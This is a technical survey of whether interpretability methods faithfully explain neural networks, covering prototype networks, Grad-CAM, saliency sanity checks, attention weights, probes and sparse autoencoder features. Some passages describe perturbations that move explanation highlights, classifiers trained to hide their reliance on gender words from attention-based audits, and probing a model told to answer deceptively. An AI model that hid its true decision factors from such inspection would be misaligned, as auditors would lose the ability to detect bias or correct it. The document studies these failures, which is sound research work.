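Even a box in exactly the right place would not show what the network found similar there. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this with the noise that moved a match from a bird's head to its stomach. They changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, to raise a prototype's similarity at a chosen place and lower it at the original one. Anyone able to alter the photograph could therefore change which part the explanation highlights without changing the decision.

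To measure how often this works, they took 200 correctly classified photographs and the five most active prototypes for each. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of the five then matched better somewhere else. By this generous criterion, the attack succeeded for 99.5 percent of photographs with one encoder and 93.0 percent with another. Training the networks on deliberately perturbed images reduced these rates to 34.0 and 27.0 percent, but it also reduced accuracy from 75.8 to 56.3 percent with the first encoder and from 79.6 to 58.8 percent with the second.

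In their other experiment, which needs no attacker, they compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, chosen at random, as low-quality JPEG files. People barely notice the artefacts, but a network can use them as a clue to the species. One network was 82.1 percent accurate when the test photographs had the same pattern of compression and 46.1 percent accurate when none were compressed. Two other networks showed similar drops. The explanations for compressed photographs still showed ordinary bird parts next to similar-looking bird parts, with no sign that compression had helped produce the match.

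This is a clear case of misdescription, because the researchers knew which irrelevant clue they had planted. Randomly compressing half of the images during training largely removed the problem. Accuracy on uncompressed photographs rose to between 76.3 and 77.7 percent, and the similarity scores became steadier. But people would take this precaution only if they already suspected compression, and nothing in the display would lead them to suspect it.

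In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), Nauta, Jutte and colleagues tried to add the missing information in words. They made five altered versions of each photograph, weakening its contrast, colour saturation or texture, shifting its hue, or warping its shapes. They then measured how much each change lowered a prototype's similarity at the same place in the grid. If turning a blue bird purple reduces the similarity from 5 to 2, hue has an importance of 3 for that match. To describe the prototype in general, they averaged these importance scores over the training photographs, giving more weight to those that match the prototype well.

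In a ProtoPNet trained on birds, one prototype showed red webbed feet. It depended most on hue and very little on shape, and its closest matches from other species also had red feet, although most people would assume that it detects webbed feet. Another prototype seemed to show a red eye, but hue mattered little, and it matched dark-eyed birds with light and dark stripes around the eye. Four prototypes of the white pelican looked much alike but depended on different properties.

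These examples are persuasive because the matching photographs agree with the scores. The statistical evidence is weaker. Nauta and colleagues compare average scores from the training and test photographs and cite extremely small p-values as confirmation that the averages don't differ, but a small p-value normally indicates that they do. The five properties also overlap, since smoothing away texture can blur a shape. The method requires five more passes through the network for each photograph, and it can reveal only properties that someone thought to alter, so it would have missed the JPEG artefacts unless compression had been one of them.

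### What the repairs cost

Relevance propagation is the way to redraw the box that takes the least work, because it doesn't change the trained network. On a laptop graphics card, it took about 1.4 times as long as SmoothGrad with ten noisy copies. But it has the usual weaknesses of heatmap methods, and researchers disagree about how well it works here. Carmichael and colleagues started from a random image and restored the original's pixels in the order each method ranked them. With a small encoder, relevance propagation needed 25.4 percent of the pixels to recover the original similarity, and the enlarged grid needed 96.8 percent. With a larger encoder, relevance propagation needed all of the pixels, and the enlarged grid needed 97.8 percent. The two papers used different networks and opposite procedures, one deleting pixels and the other restoring them, so the advantage of relevance propagation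 may not hold for every encoder.

Wolf and colleagues instead give each pixel a Shapley value for its effect on the distance between the photograph and the prototype. They first remove the logarithm from ProtoPNet's similarity formula so that the class scores depend linearly on the distances. To test their method, they blacked out the highest-ranked pixels in the photographs that the prototypes came from and measured how far the encoded vector moved. On one bird network, their method scored 3.72 and the enlarged grid 0.0004. The test itself may explain part of this difference, because the enlarged grid ranks the pixels of one compact area highest, whereas scattered black pixels can disrupt the whole image.

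Even approximating these Shapley values took about 90 minutes per photograph on a data-centre graphics processor. The maps are also harder to read because they cover most of the bird and often much of the background, so a designer can no longer cut out a neat picture of a beak. Wolf and colleagues consider these maps more accurate, since the prototypes depended on most of the image. They call the maps faithful because Shapley values satisfy formal rules, but Létoffé and colleagues have shown that a Shapley value can be zero for a feature that guaranteed the output.

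Another approach is to change the network so that a small box becomes accurate. Carmichael and colleagues take the grid from an earlier layer of the encoder, where each cell has a smaller receptive field, and draw the box around exactly the pixels that can affect the cell. The networks' accuracy was 75.3 percent when a cell covered 9.7 percent of the image on average, 79.8 percent at 52.5 percent and 80.1 percent at 70.4 percent. Their most accurate network reached 81.8 percent. They count it among the networks that locate parts, but by their own argument it doesn't, because each of its cells covers the whole image.

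Sacha and colleagues keep the large receptive field and train the network to rely on it less. During training, they show each photograph a second time with everything outside the box blacked out, and penalize any change in the prototype's similarity map. They also hide random rectangles in the training photographs. Showing each photograph twice adds about 40 percent to the training time, while the rectangles add almost nothing. For ProtoPNet, the rectangles alone reduced the activation lost from 23.7 to 5.0 percent and raised accuracy from 76.4 to 78.6 percent, so of these repairs they give the most benefit for the added training time. But they don't guarantee anything about a particular photograph, and ProtoPool barely improved with either method.

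These methods all address where a match came from, so none of them would show a user that a correctly placed box around a pair of feet stands for the colour red.

### What remained open in 2025

Most of this evidence dates from 2020 to 2024 and concerns photographs of birds. Elhadri and colleagues' survey of work up to 2025 still lists both kinds of problem as open. Boxes and matches can be misaligned, especially in medical images, and a similarity score doesn't show whether colour, shape or texture produced it. ProtoTree can give similarities above 0.96 to pairs of image parts that look quite different to people. One newer network, LucidPPN, separates out colour but still mixes shape and texture.

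The survey also criticizes the use of rectangular boxes. In a network that estimates house prices from pictures of neighbourhoods, each box contains several things, and users may assume the network relied on whichever one they already expected to matter. Networks that combine several kinds of data may have nothing to display. The prototypes of one such network, MMPNet, encode patterns across several types of measurement over time, and no one can turn them back into a form that people can inspect.

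Some researchers have asked people to look through a network's prototypes and remove the bad ones. Elhadri and colleagues point out that this works only if people can tell what each prototype represents. A reviewer who trusted the enlarged grid and deleted every prototype that seemed to show background would have removed more than a third of ProtoTree's prototypes. According to relevance propagation, all but one of those deleted were responding to the bird.

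## Heatmaps and attention weights that leave out later computation

A prototype network computes its class scores from the prototype matches with a single weighted sum. Many other explanations are taken from earlier in a model, with more computation between them and the output. A heatmap can show where an image network's internal features respond strongly, and attention weights show how heavily a language model draws on each word. Neither identifies the evidence that decided the output unless it also accounts for what the later layers do with these signals.

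### How Grad-CAM can highlight the wrong place

For each feature, a convolutional network computes a grid of activations called a feature map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues proposed a popular way of combining these maps into one heatmap per class in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It uses the gradient of the class's logit, which measures how fast the logit would rise if one activation increased slightly. The method averages each feature's gradients over all the cells of the grid, then uses the averages as weights:

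importance of feature k = the average, over all cells, of the gradient for k

heat at a cell = the sum, over all features, of (importance of k) × (activation of k at that cell)

Grad-CAM then sets negative values to zero, to show only evidence for the class, and enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph.

The averaging discards information about where a feature helped. Suppose a network has one feature and a grid of two cells.

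| Cell | Activation | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Right | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM reproduces the activations and makes the left cell the brightest. But the left cell lowered the class's logit by 2, and all the support came from the right cell.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, pointed out this flaw and proposed a simple fix. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own cell and adds up the products over all features. In the example, it gives −2 and 3.

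If the feature maps feed directly into one fully connected layer, each feature has a separate class weight at every cell, and the gradient equals that weight. HiResCAM's products are then the exact contributions to the logit, and they add up to it apart from a constant. Grad-CAM replaces each feature's separate weights with their average, which the network never uses.

Many networks, including ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, avoid this error because they average each feature map before the last layer, which gives a feature the same weight at every cell. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore produce identical heatmaps when applied to the last feature maps of these networks. The two can differ in networks that end in several fully connected layers, but neither is guaranteed to show the locations the model used.

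Draelos and Carin therefore altered a ResNet and a DenseNet so that the methods could differ, and compared them on 1,449 photographs of everyday objects. They report that HiResCAM's distance from the locations the model used was always zero, while Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the object and network. HiResCAM's zero follows from their proof and isn't an independent measurement. Grad-CAM's figures show how far its heatmaps differ from HiResCAM's.

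The less faithful heatmaps often looked better. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps from the altered ResNet. For most kinds of object, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, 53 percent of answers chose Grad-CAM's highlight as more focused and 26 percent chose HiResCAM's. Grad-CAM's highlights also overlapped slightly more with hand-drawn outlines of the objects.

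Researchers have used a heatmap's overlap with the labeled object as a measure of quality, but Draelos and Carin argue that it can't test an explanation. If a network recognizes trains by their tracks, a faithful heatmap should highlight the tracks, which lie outside the train, and will score badly. The choice of heatmap method could matter in medicine. In two chest scans where a network had predicted lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

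HiResCAM still shows contributions to only one class, so a user who wants to know why the network chose a tern over a gull would need to subtract the gull's heatmap from the tern's. Each heatmap cell can also depend on pixels far outside its own square, as in ProtoPNet.

### Randomizing the weights

Draelos and Carin could prove what HiResCAM shows because so little computation follows the last feature maps. For methods that trace a class score all the way back to the pixels, researchers rely more on experiments. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that hardly changes can't explain how the trained network made its predictions.

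The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their heatmaps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it traces the gradient back through the network, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's result by Grad-CAM's. Adebayo and colleagues found that the failing heatmaps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any trained model. This suggests that people can't judge by eye whether a heatmap depends on the model.

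Two other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. The other, Integrated Gradients, handles cases where the gradient is zero even though the input mattered. Suppose an output equals its input up to a maximum of 1, and the input is 3. Changing the input slightly has no effect, so the gradient is zero, but setting the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient between a reference value, here 0, and the actual value. The gradient is 1 for the first third of that range and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying this average by 3, the difference between the two values, gives the correct effect of 1.

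When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the top layers, the new scores from both methods almost immediately lost any correlation with the old ones, counting positive and negative signs. But a person could still make out the bird in the heatmap after they had randomized several more blocks of layers. Multiplying by the pixel values preserves the picture's structure. A black background with a value of zero, for instance, stays blank whatever the weights are.

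Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95 percent of the labels. Such a network can't have learned any real relation between digits and their names. Guided Backpropagation still assigned positive importance to most of a handwritten 0, so its heatmap looked much like a sensible explanation.

The outcome of a randomization test can depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images of several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed, because its heatmaps for trained networks highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those for a random network. In an ordinary photograph of one object, even a method that responds to the weights may naturally highlight the outline.

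Passing is also weak evidence of faithfulness. The test can detect a method that ignores the weights, but a method that combines them incorrectly can still pass. Grad-CAM passed, although it can highlight a cell that counted against the class.

### Why some heatmaps barely depend on later layers

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found the same insensitivity to later layers in a larger family of methods, including common versions of relevance propagation. They also found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that had kept Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps identical even after the early layers were randomized. Their own tests confirmed that Guided Backpropagation is insensitive to the later layers, which determine the class.

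One common form of relevance propagation starts with a class's logit and, at each layer, divides each unit's score among the units in the previous layer in proportion to their positive contributions, ignoring negative ones. To see what happens over many layers, suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes two-thirds of its score to the unit directly before it and one-third to the other unit in that previous layer.

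| Layers traced back | Starting from "cat" | Starting from "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) |
| 2 | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.44, 0.56) |
| 3 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |

After three layers, the explanations of "cat" and "dog" are almost the same. Each step multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. The result is a mixture of the matrix's columns, so it lies between them, and each further matrix narrows the range of possible directions. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1 as more are multiplied together. A rank-1 matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. Heatmap software rescales the values for display, so the picture is then the same for every class, except that its sign may flip.

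Negative entries can prevent this convergence. For example, a matrix that turns (1, 0) into (1, 1) and (0, 1) into (−1, 1) keeps the two vectors at right angles, however many times you apply it. The ordinary gradient uses the network's negative weights as well as its positive ones, and it doesn't converge like this.

Sixt and colleagues tested two large image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, on 200 photographs. For the methods that converged, the heatmap for the correct class was almost identical to the heatmap for a class chosen at random. In one VGG-16 example, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph barely differed. The effect was also nearly complete in a small network with six layers, so it doesn't require a very deep one.

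The following table combines their results with those of Adebayo and colleagues.

| Method | What determines the heatmap | Effect of randomizing later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a slight change in each pixel | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Activations weighted by average gradients | Changes |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Gradients multiplied by pixel values or by differences from a reference | Signs change, but the image's outline remains |
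| DeepLIFT | Differences from a reference, traced back with both signs | Changes |
| Guided Backpropagation | Gradients with negative values removed along the way | Barely changes |
| Relevance propagation using only positive contributions | Shares of the logit, passed back layer by layer | Barely changes |

DeepLIFT was the only method with modified backpropagation rules that passed Sixt and colleagues' tests. It keeps positive and negative scores separate but lets each influence the other as it traces them back. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods, as their theory predicts. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports that DeepLIFT's explanations change when the model's weights are randomized.

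Developers of relevance propagation have tried using a rule that keeps both positive and negative contributions in the last fully connected layers, and the older kind of rule in the convolutional layers. When Sixt and colleagues randomized the weights of VGG-16, the heatmaps from this combination did change, but mostly by making large areas stronger or weaker, without picking out different details. With ResNet-50, the combination didn't solve the problem.

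These results also matter for using relevance propagation to locate prototype matches, as in ProtoTree. If the propagation rule converges, two prototypes that match at the same place for different reasons could get nearly the same heatmap. Comparing the heatmaps of several prototypes at one location would show whether this happens.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because the usual test photographs contain only one kind of object, so people don't see that the heatmap for another class is the same. They also say the problem may not matter in some applications. In brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, for instance, simple local patterns may be enough to predict the disease, and there is little conflicting evidence to separate.

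*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) instead interprets these heatmaps as representations of the information a network used, rather than scores for its inputs. That could explain why they show such clear outlines, but it wouldn't help a user who wants to know which part of the photograph made the network choose one class over another.

### Attention weights and the vectors they multiply

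An attention layer updates the vector at one position in a text by drawing on the vectors at other positions. It gives each position an attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. Researchers often display these weights by shading the words, on the assumption that the darkest words mattered most. But the layer multiplies each weight by a transformed version of the word's vector:

output = the sum, over all words, of (attention weight) × (transformed value vector)

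Suppose two words have attention weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and their transformed vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 2.0. The first word adds a vector of length 0.07 and the second adds one of length 0.60. A heatmap shaded by attention weight would make the first word more than twice as dark as the second, although the second adds a vector over eight times as long.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. They tested this on the language model BERT, using 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier researchers had found that BERT gives very large attention weights to a marker that separates passages, but that changing those weights hardly affects its predictions.

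Vector lengths explain the puzzle, because the heads that gave a separator the most attention weight tended to multiply that weight by a short vector. The rank correlation between a separator's attention weight and its vector length was −0.69, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary words. Vector length also reduces the influence of common words in BERT. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while a word's frequency had almost no relation to its attention weight (0.06).

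The length of the vector a word contributes is a better guide to its effect than its attention weight, but length leaves out direction. Suppose two words contribute (0.07, 0) and (0, 0.60), and the next layer uses only the first coordinate of the output. Then only the first word has any effect, although its vector is much shorter. Long vectors that point in opposite directions can also cancel each other. To find a word's effect on a class score, a researcher has to follow its vector through the remaining layers.

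### Changing the attention weights

The best-known debate about attention began with text classifiers much simpler than BERT. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly studied BiLSTMs, networks that read a text in both directions before a single attention layer combines the results. They compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in output after deleting the word.

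The average rank correlation with the gradient ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the task and class, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In simpler networks that process each word separately before the attention layer, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. This is probably because a BiLSTM mixes information from neighbouring words into each position, so a high weight on "waste" applies to a vector that may also represent the words around it.

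Jain and Wallace also changed the weights while keeping everything else fixed. In one negative film review, the network gave "waste" a high weight. They found other weights that emphasized "was" and left the prediction practically unchanged. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They could find very different weights that produced almost the same output for many texts in their collections. Diabetes detection in hospital records was an exception. When the network had predicted diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the output, probably because a few words revealed the diagnosis.

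Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the highest attention weight to zero and rescaled the others. On a task with ten topics, this changed the predicted topic for about 9 percent of texts, compared with about 2 percent when they removed a random weight. The highest weight therefore mattered more than a random one, but usually not enough to change the prediction. Removing one sentence may change nothing if another also reveals the topic.

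They then ranked the words or sentences by attention weight, by the gradient with respect to that weight, by the product of the two, and at random, and removed them in each order until the prediction changed. A ranking that reflects importance should need only a few removals. In every network that mixed information between positions before applying attention, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking outnumbered the texts where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. The product often needed slightly fewer removals than the gradient. This fits the pattern in prototype networks, where an activation's effect on the output depends on the class weight that multiplies it.

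In networks without such mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance, which seems a fairer summary of both papers than Jain and Wallace's title.

### The defence of attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, although a network computes its weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the network. No one had shown that a trained network would produce those alternative weights. They also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

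Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the classifiers needed attention at all. When every word got equal weight, the F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news task. Changing the weights can't show much about attention in a network that works about as well without it, so they dropped the two news tasks. They also trained each network eight times from different random starting points. On the diabetes task, the attention weights for negative cases varied a lot between runs, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights less surprising.

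Next, they trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights. They succeeded on all four remaining tasks, although the weights usually couldn't differ as much as Jain and Wallace's without making the predictions somewhat worse. Finally, they gave fixed attention weights from several sources to a simple network that processes each word without its context. The table shows that network's F1 scores.

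| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| BiLSTM trained to use different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights clearly pick out informative words, and on three of the four tasks the alternative weights are much worse at this. But this result is about how useful the words are to another network. The BiLSTM with the alternative weights made almost the same predictions as the original, so it must have got the information in some other way. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that such networks should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the one faithful account of a decision. Their experiments give more support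 to attention as a plausible explanation than as a faithful one.

### Low attention to words that still matter

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that someone could exploit this gap. They trained classifiers to give very little attention to chosen words while still relying on them. One task was to decide from a short biography whether a person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Most surgeons in the data were men, and the researchers strengthened that pattern so that the classifiers would use words such as "she" and "Mr."

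| BiLSTM classifier | Accuracy | Attention on gender words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, gender words removed | 93.3% | – |
| Ordinary training | 96.4% | 50.3% |
| Trained to give gender words little attention | 96.4% | 0.08% |

Three graduate students each looked at 50 biographies shaded by attention. They thought gender had influenced 66 percent of the ordinary network's predictions and none of the manipulated network's. They rated how well the shading captured the deciding factors at 3.00 out of 4 for the ordinary network and 2.67 for the manipulated one, so the false explanation was nearly as convincing. Three people are too few to estimate how often others would be misled, but gender almost completely disappeared from the shading regardless of their opinions.

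The networks kept the information in at least two ways. In a related task, where pronouns alone determined the label, a BiLSTM passed information about the pronouns to neighbouring positions before the attention layer. When Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on the pronouns to zero, the network still classified over 99 percent of the texts correctly. A simpler network, which can't pass information between positions, instead made the pronouns' vectors much longer, which offset their tiny weights. When the researchers set the pronouns' attention to zero in this network, its accuracy fell to about 50 percent.

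Multiplying weights by vector lengths, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, should therefore reveal the simpler network's method but not the BiLSTM's. In the BiLSTM, a large weighted vector at a neighbouring word may carry information from the pronoun, so shading that word would point readers to the wrong source.

Not every network could stay accurate with less attention on the relevant words. On a film-review task with irrelevant sentences added, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9 to about 61 percent when the researchers reduced its attention to the review itself, while BERT's stayed at about 91 percent. On the surgeon task, the highest attention to gender words from any of the BERT heads in question fell from 99.7 percent to less than 0.001 percent, with almost no change in accuracy. An auditor who inspected those heads one by one would have found no sign that the model used gender words.

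### Attention and heatmaps in transformers

As *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out, the attention debate mostly concerned BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism, so its numerical results don't carry over directly to transformers, the type of network behind most current language models and many image models. The underlying difficulty is probably greater in transformers. Even the small version of BERT, a transformer, has 144 attention heads, and each layer after the first works on vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. A display of one head's weights leaves out that head's value vectors, the other heads and all the later layers.

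The same paper questions why researchers use attention as an explanation when saliency methods exist. A gradient from the output back to the input words takes every layer into account, though it only measures the effect of slight changes to the input. But switching to a saliency method doesn't settle which words to show. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that anyone who presents a heatmap should also state the assumptions behind it, such as the reference value or the rule for passing scores back through the model.

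Some recent systems still present attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case and shows how much attention each sentence received. The paper repeats Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that attention need not be the only explanation. It also tests how the predictions change when the sentences with the most attention are removed. This test supports the explanation better than the weights alone, because the change in prediction reflects all the later computation. Comparing the result with the effect of removing the same number of sentences chosen at random or by gradient would show whether the attention weights identify the sentences that most affect the prediction.

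Randomization tests are also still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents HiT, an image transformer designed to show the importance of each patch of a photograph. Randomizing its layers changed the heatmaps considerably, which the paper takes as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model actually uses. The test rules out a heatmap that merely traces the outlines in the photograph, but it would miss an error like Grad-CAM's, where the heatmap depends on the trained weights but assigns their effects to the wrong patches.

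## Internal features that are active but do not drive the output

Unlike a prototype network, a language model doesn't come with a list of features, so researchers have to find them in its internal states. Each transformer layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, and the final vector determines the score of every possible next token. A researcher can examine this vector after any layer and find a direction in it that corresponds to, say, the past tense. The remaining layers may amplify that signal, leave it unused or cancel it.

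### Information a probe can read but the model doesn't use

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. A linear probe computes

prediction = g(w · h + b)

where h is the internal vector, w and b are the numbers the probe learns, and g turns the result into a probability. If a probe can predict the tense of a sentence, the vector contains information about tense. But the probe has its own weights, and the model's next layer has different ones. Suppose the vector has two numbers, one for tense and one for topic, and the next layer multiplies them by 0 and 2. The probe could recover the tense perfectly, although changing it would never affect the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes such information as "leftover" from earlier processing.

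Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) deliberately created this situation in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from these networks with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. For networks trained on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses, accuracy was 80 to 83 percent. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks used. In a separate comparison that started from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell to between 60 and 63 percent, still above chance.

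In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's internal vectors and measured how much its word predictions changed. They found no correlation between how accurately a probe could read a property and how much the predictions depended on it.

A failed probe is also weak evidence that a vector lacks a property. A model can represent many overlapping features in one vector, and *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a linear probe may then miss a property that the vector does represent.

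### Splitting an internal state into features

A probe looks for one property that a researcher chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of features from a model's internal vectors without any labels. It is a small network that rewrites each vector in two steps:

activations = σ(vector × encoder weights + constant)

reconstruction = activations × decoder weights + constant

The function σ sets most activations to zero, so the reconstruction is a sum of only a few active features. The encoder weights determine which inputs activate a feature, and the decoder weights determine what the feature adds to the reconstructed vector. Neither set of weights shows what the model's later layers do with that vector.

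In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features a probe relies on with those a model relies on. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, to answer deceptively when asked whether simple statements were true or false. An existing probe could be used to tell from the model's internal vectors whether a statement was true. The researchers ranked 16,384 autoencoder features by how closely each one's decoder vector aligned with the probe, then ranked them again by the size of their gradients for the margin between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one.

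They then removed three equally large groups of features from the internal vector and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| Features removed | Main test | Average of five repeats | Separate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13–27% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| High only in the probe's ranking | 6.1% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The features that only the probe relied on mostly changed the probe's own reading. But their contrast with the first group is smaller on separate data than in the main test, and part of it comes from the design, because the first group was chosen for its effect on the model.

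Tiwari and colleagues also ranked features only by their alignment with the probe, although a feature contributes to the probe's reading in proportion to its activation times its alignment. ProtoTEx's displays have the opposite problem, because they use similarities without weights. When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 features by a method that used both activation and alignment, removing them changed 17.6 percent of the answers, compared with 6.1 percent for the 16 best-aligned features. Some of the gap between probe and model therefore came from how the researchers had ranked the probe's features.

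### Describing a feature by its inputs or its outputs

Researchers usually name an autoencoder feature by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and asking a language model what they have in common. This can miss how the feature affects the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly in sentences about competition in business and finance, but makes the model write about war when amplified. Both observations are needed to infer the feature's likely role, which is to promote "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

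One study compared the usual descriptions of features with two kinds based on outputs. One lists the tokens that score highest when the feature's vector is multiplied directly by the model's final weights. The other lists the tokens whose scores change most when the feature is amplified.

Each description was then tested in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five activated it more on average. For the output test, a second model read three sets of generated text and had to pick the set produced by amplifying the described feature, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Descriptions based on inputs did better on the input test and worse on the output test, often by as much as 15 to 30 percent. Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results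 on both tests.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read pairs of descriptions for 100 features. The descriptions were similar for 41 percent of the features and had no clear connection for 13 percent. For the rest, they complemented each other or differed in how general they were. These figures probably understate the disagreement, because the sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests.

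A description based on inputs also depends on which texts the researchers search. Some features seem "dead" because none of those texts activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-based descriptions to write new prompts, which activated 62 percent of these features in one group and 9 percent in another. Most of the successful prompts contained just a start marker and one token, so they show that the features can activate but not that they matter in ordinary text.

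### Choosing features by their effect

The difference matters for steering, which means amplifying a feature to push a model's text towards a concept. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give each feature two scores in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens its vector favours most. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of a favoured token after a neutral prompt.

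One feature in an early layer of Gemma-2 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of only 0.000005. Moderate amplification had no useful effect, and stronger amplification made the model repeat "school", as though it were continuing from "primary". A feature in a later layer has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair. More generally, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to have input scores near zero and high output scores.

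Arad and colleagues then tested whether discarding features with low output scores improves steering. They rated the generated text on the presence of the intended concept, fluency and instruction-following, and combined the ratings into one score.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, earlier published result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, rerun without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
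| Autoencoder features, low output scores removed | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The reported two- to threefold improvement compares the filtered features with the earlier published result. Compared with the paper's own rerun, the score rose by 86 percent at layer 20 and 21 percent at layer 31. Each feature in the test stands for one concept, so the filtered average also appears to leave out the concepts whose features the filter removed. The experiment shows that output scores help predict which features will steer well, but not that filtering makes steering work for every concept.

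A low output score doesn't prove that a feature has no effect, because the score counts only tokens that the feature's vector directly promotes. Features in the middle layers often scored low on both measures. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes how such a feature can still affect the output by changing which earlier words an attention head draws on, even if the feature doesn't correspond to any recognizable token.

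A high output score shows what a feature can do at an extreme activation, but not how much the feature contributed to an ordinary output.

### Signals that the next layer cancels

A feature can be strongly active at one layer and gone after the next. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured whether neighbouring layers add vectors that point in similar or opposite directions. In five of seven model families, the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. Unrelated vectors with this many dimensions would have a similarity close to zero.

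When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. Of the 50 strongest directions in each contribution, the next layer removed some almost entirely and strengthened others.

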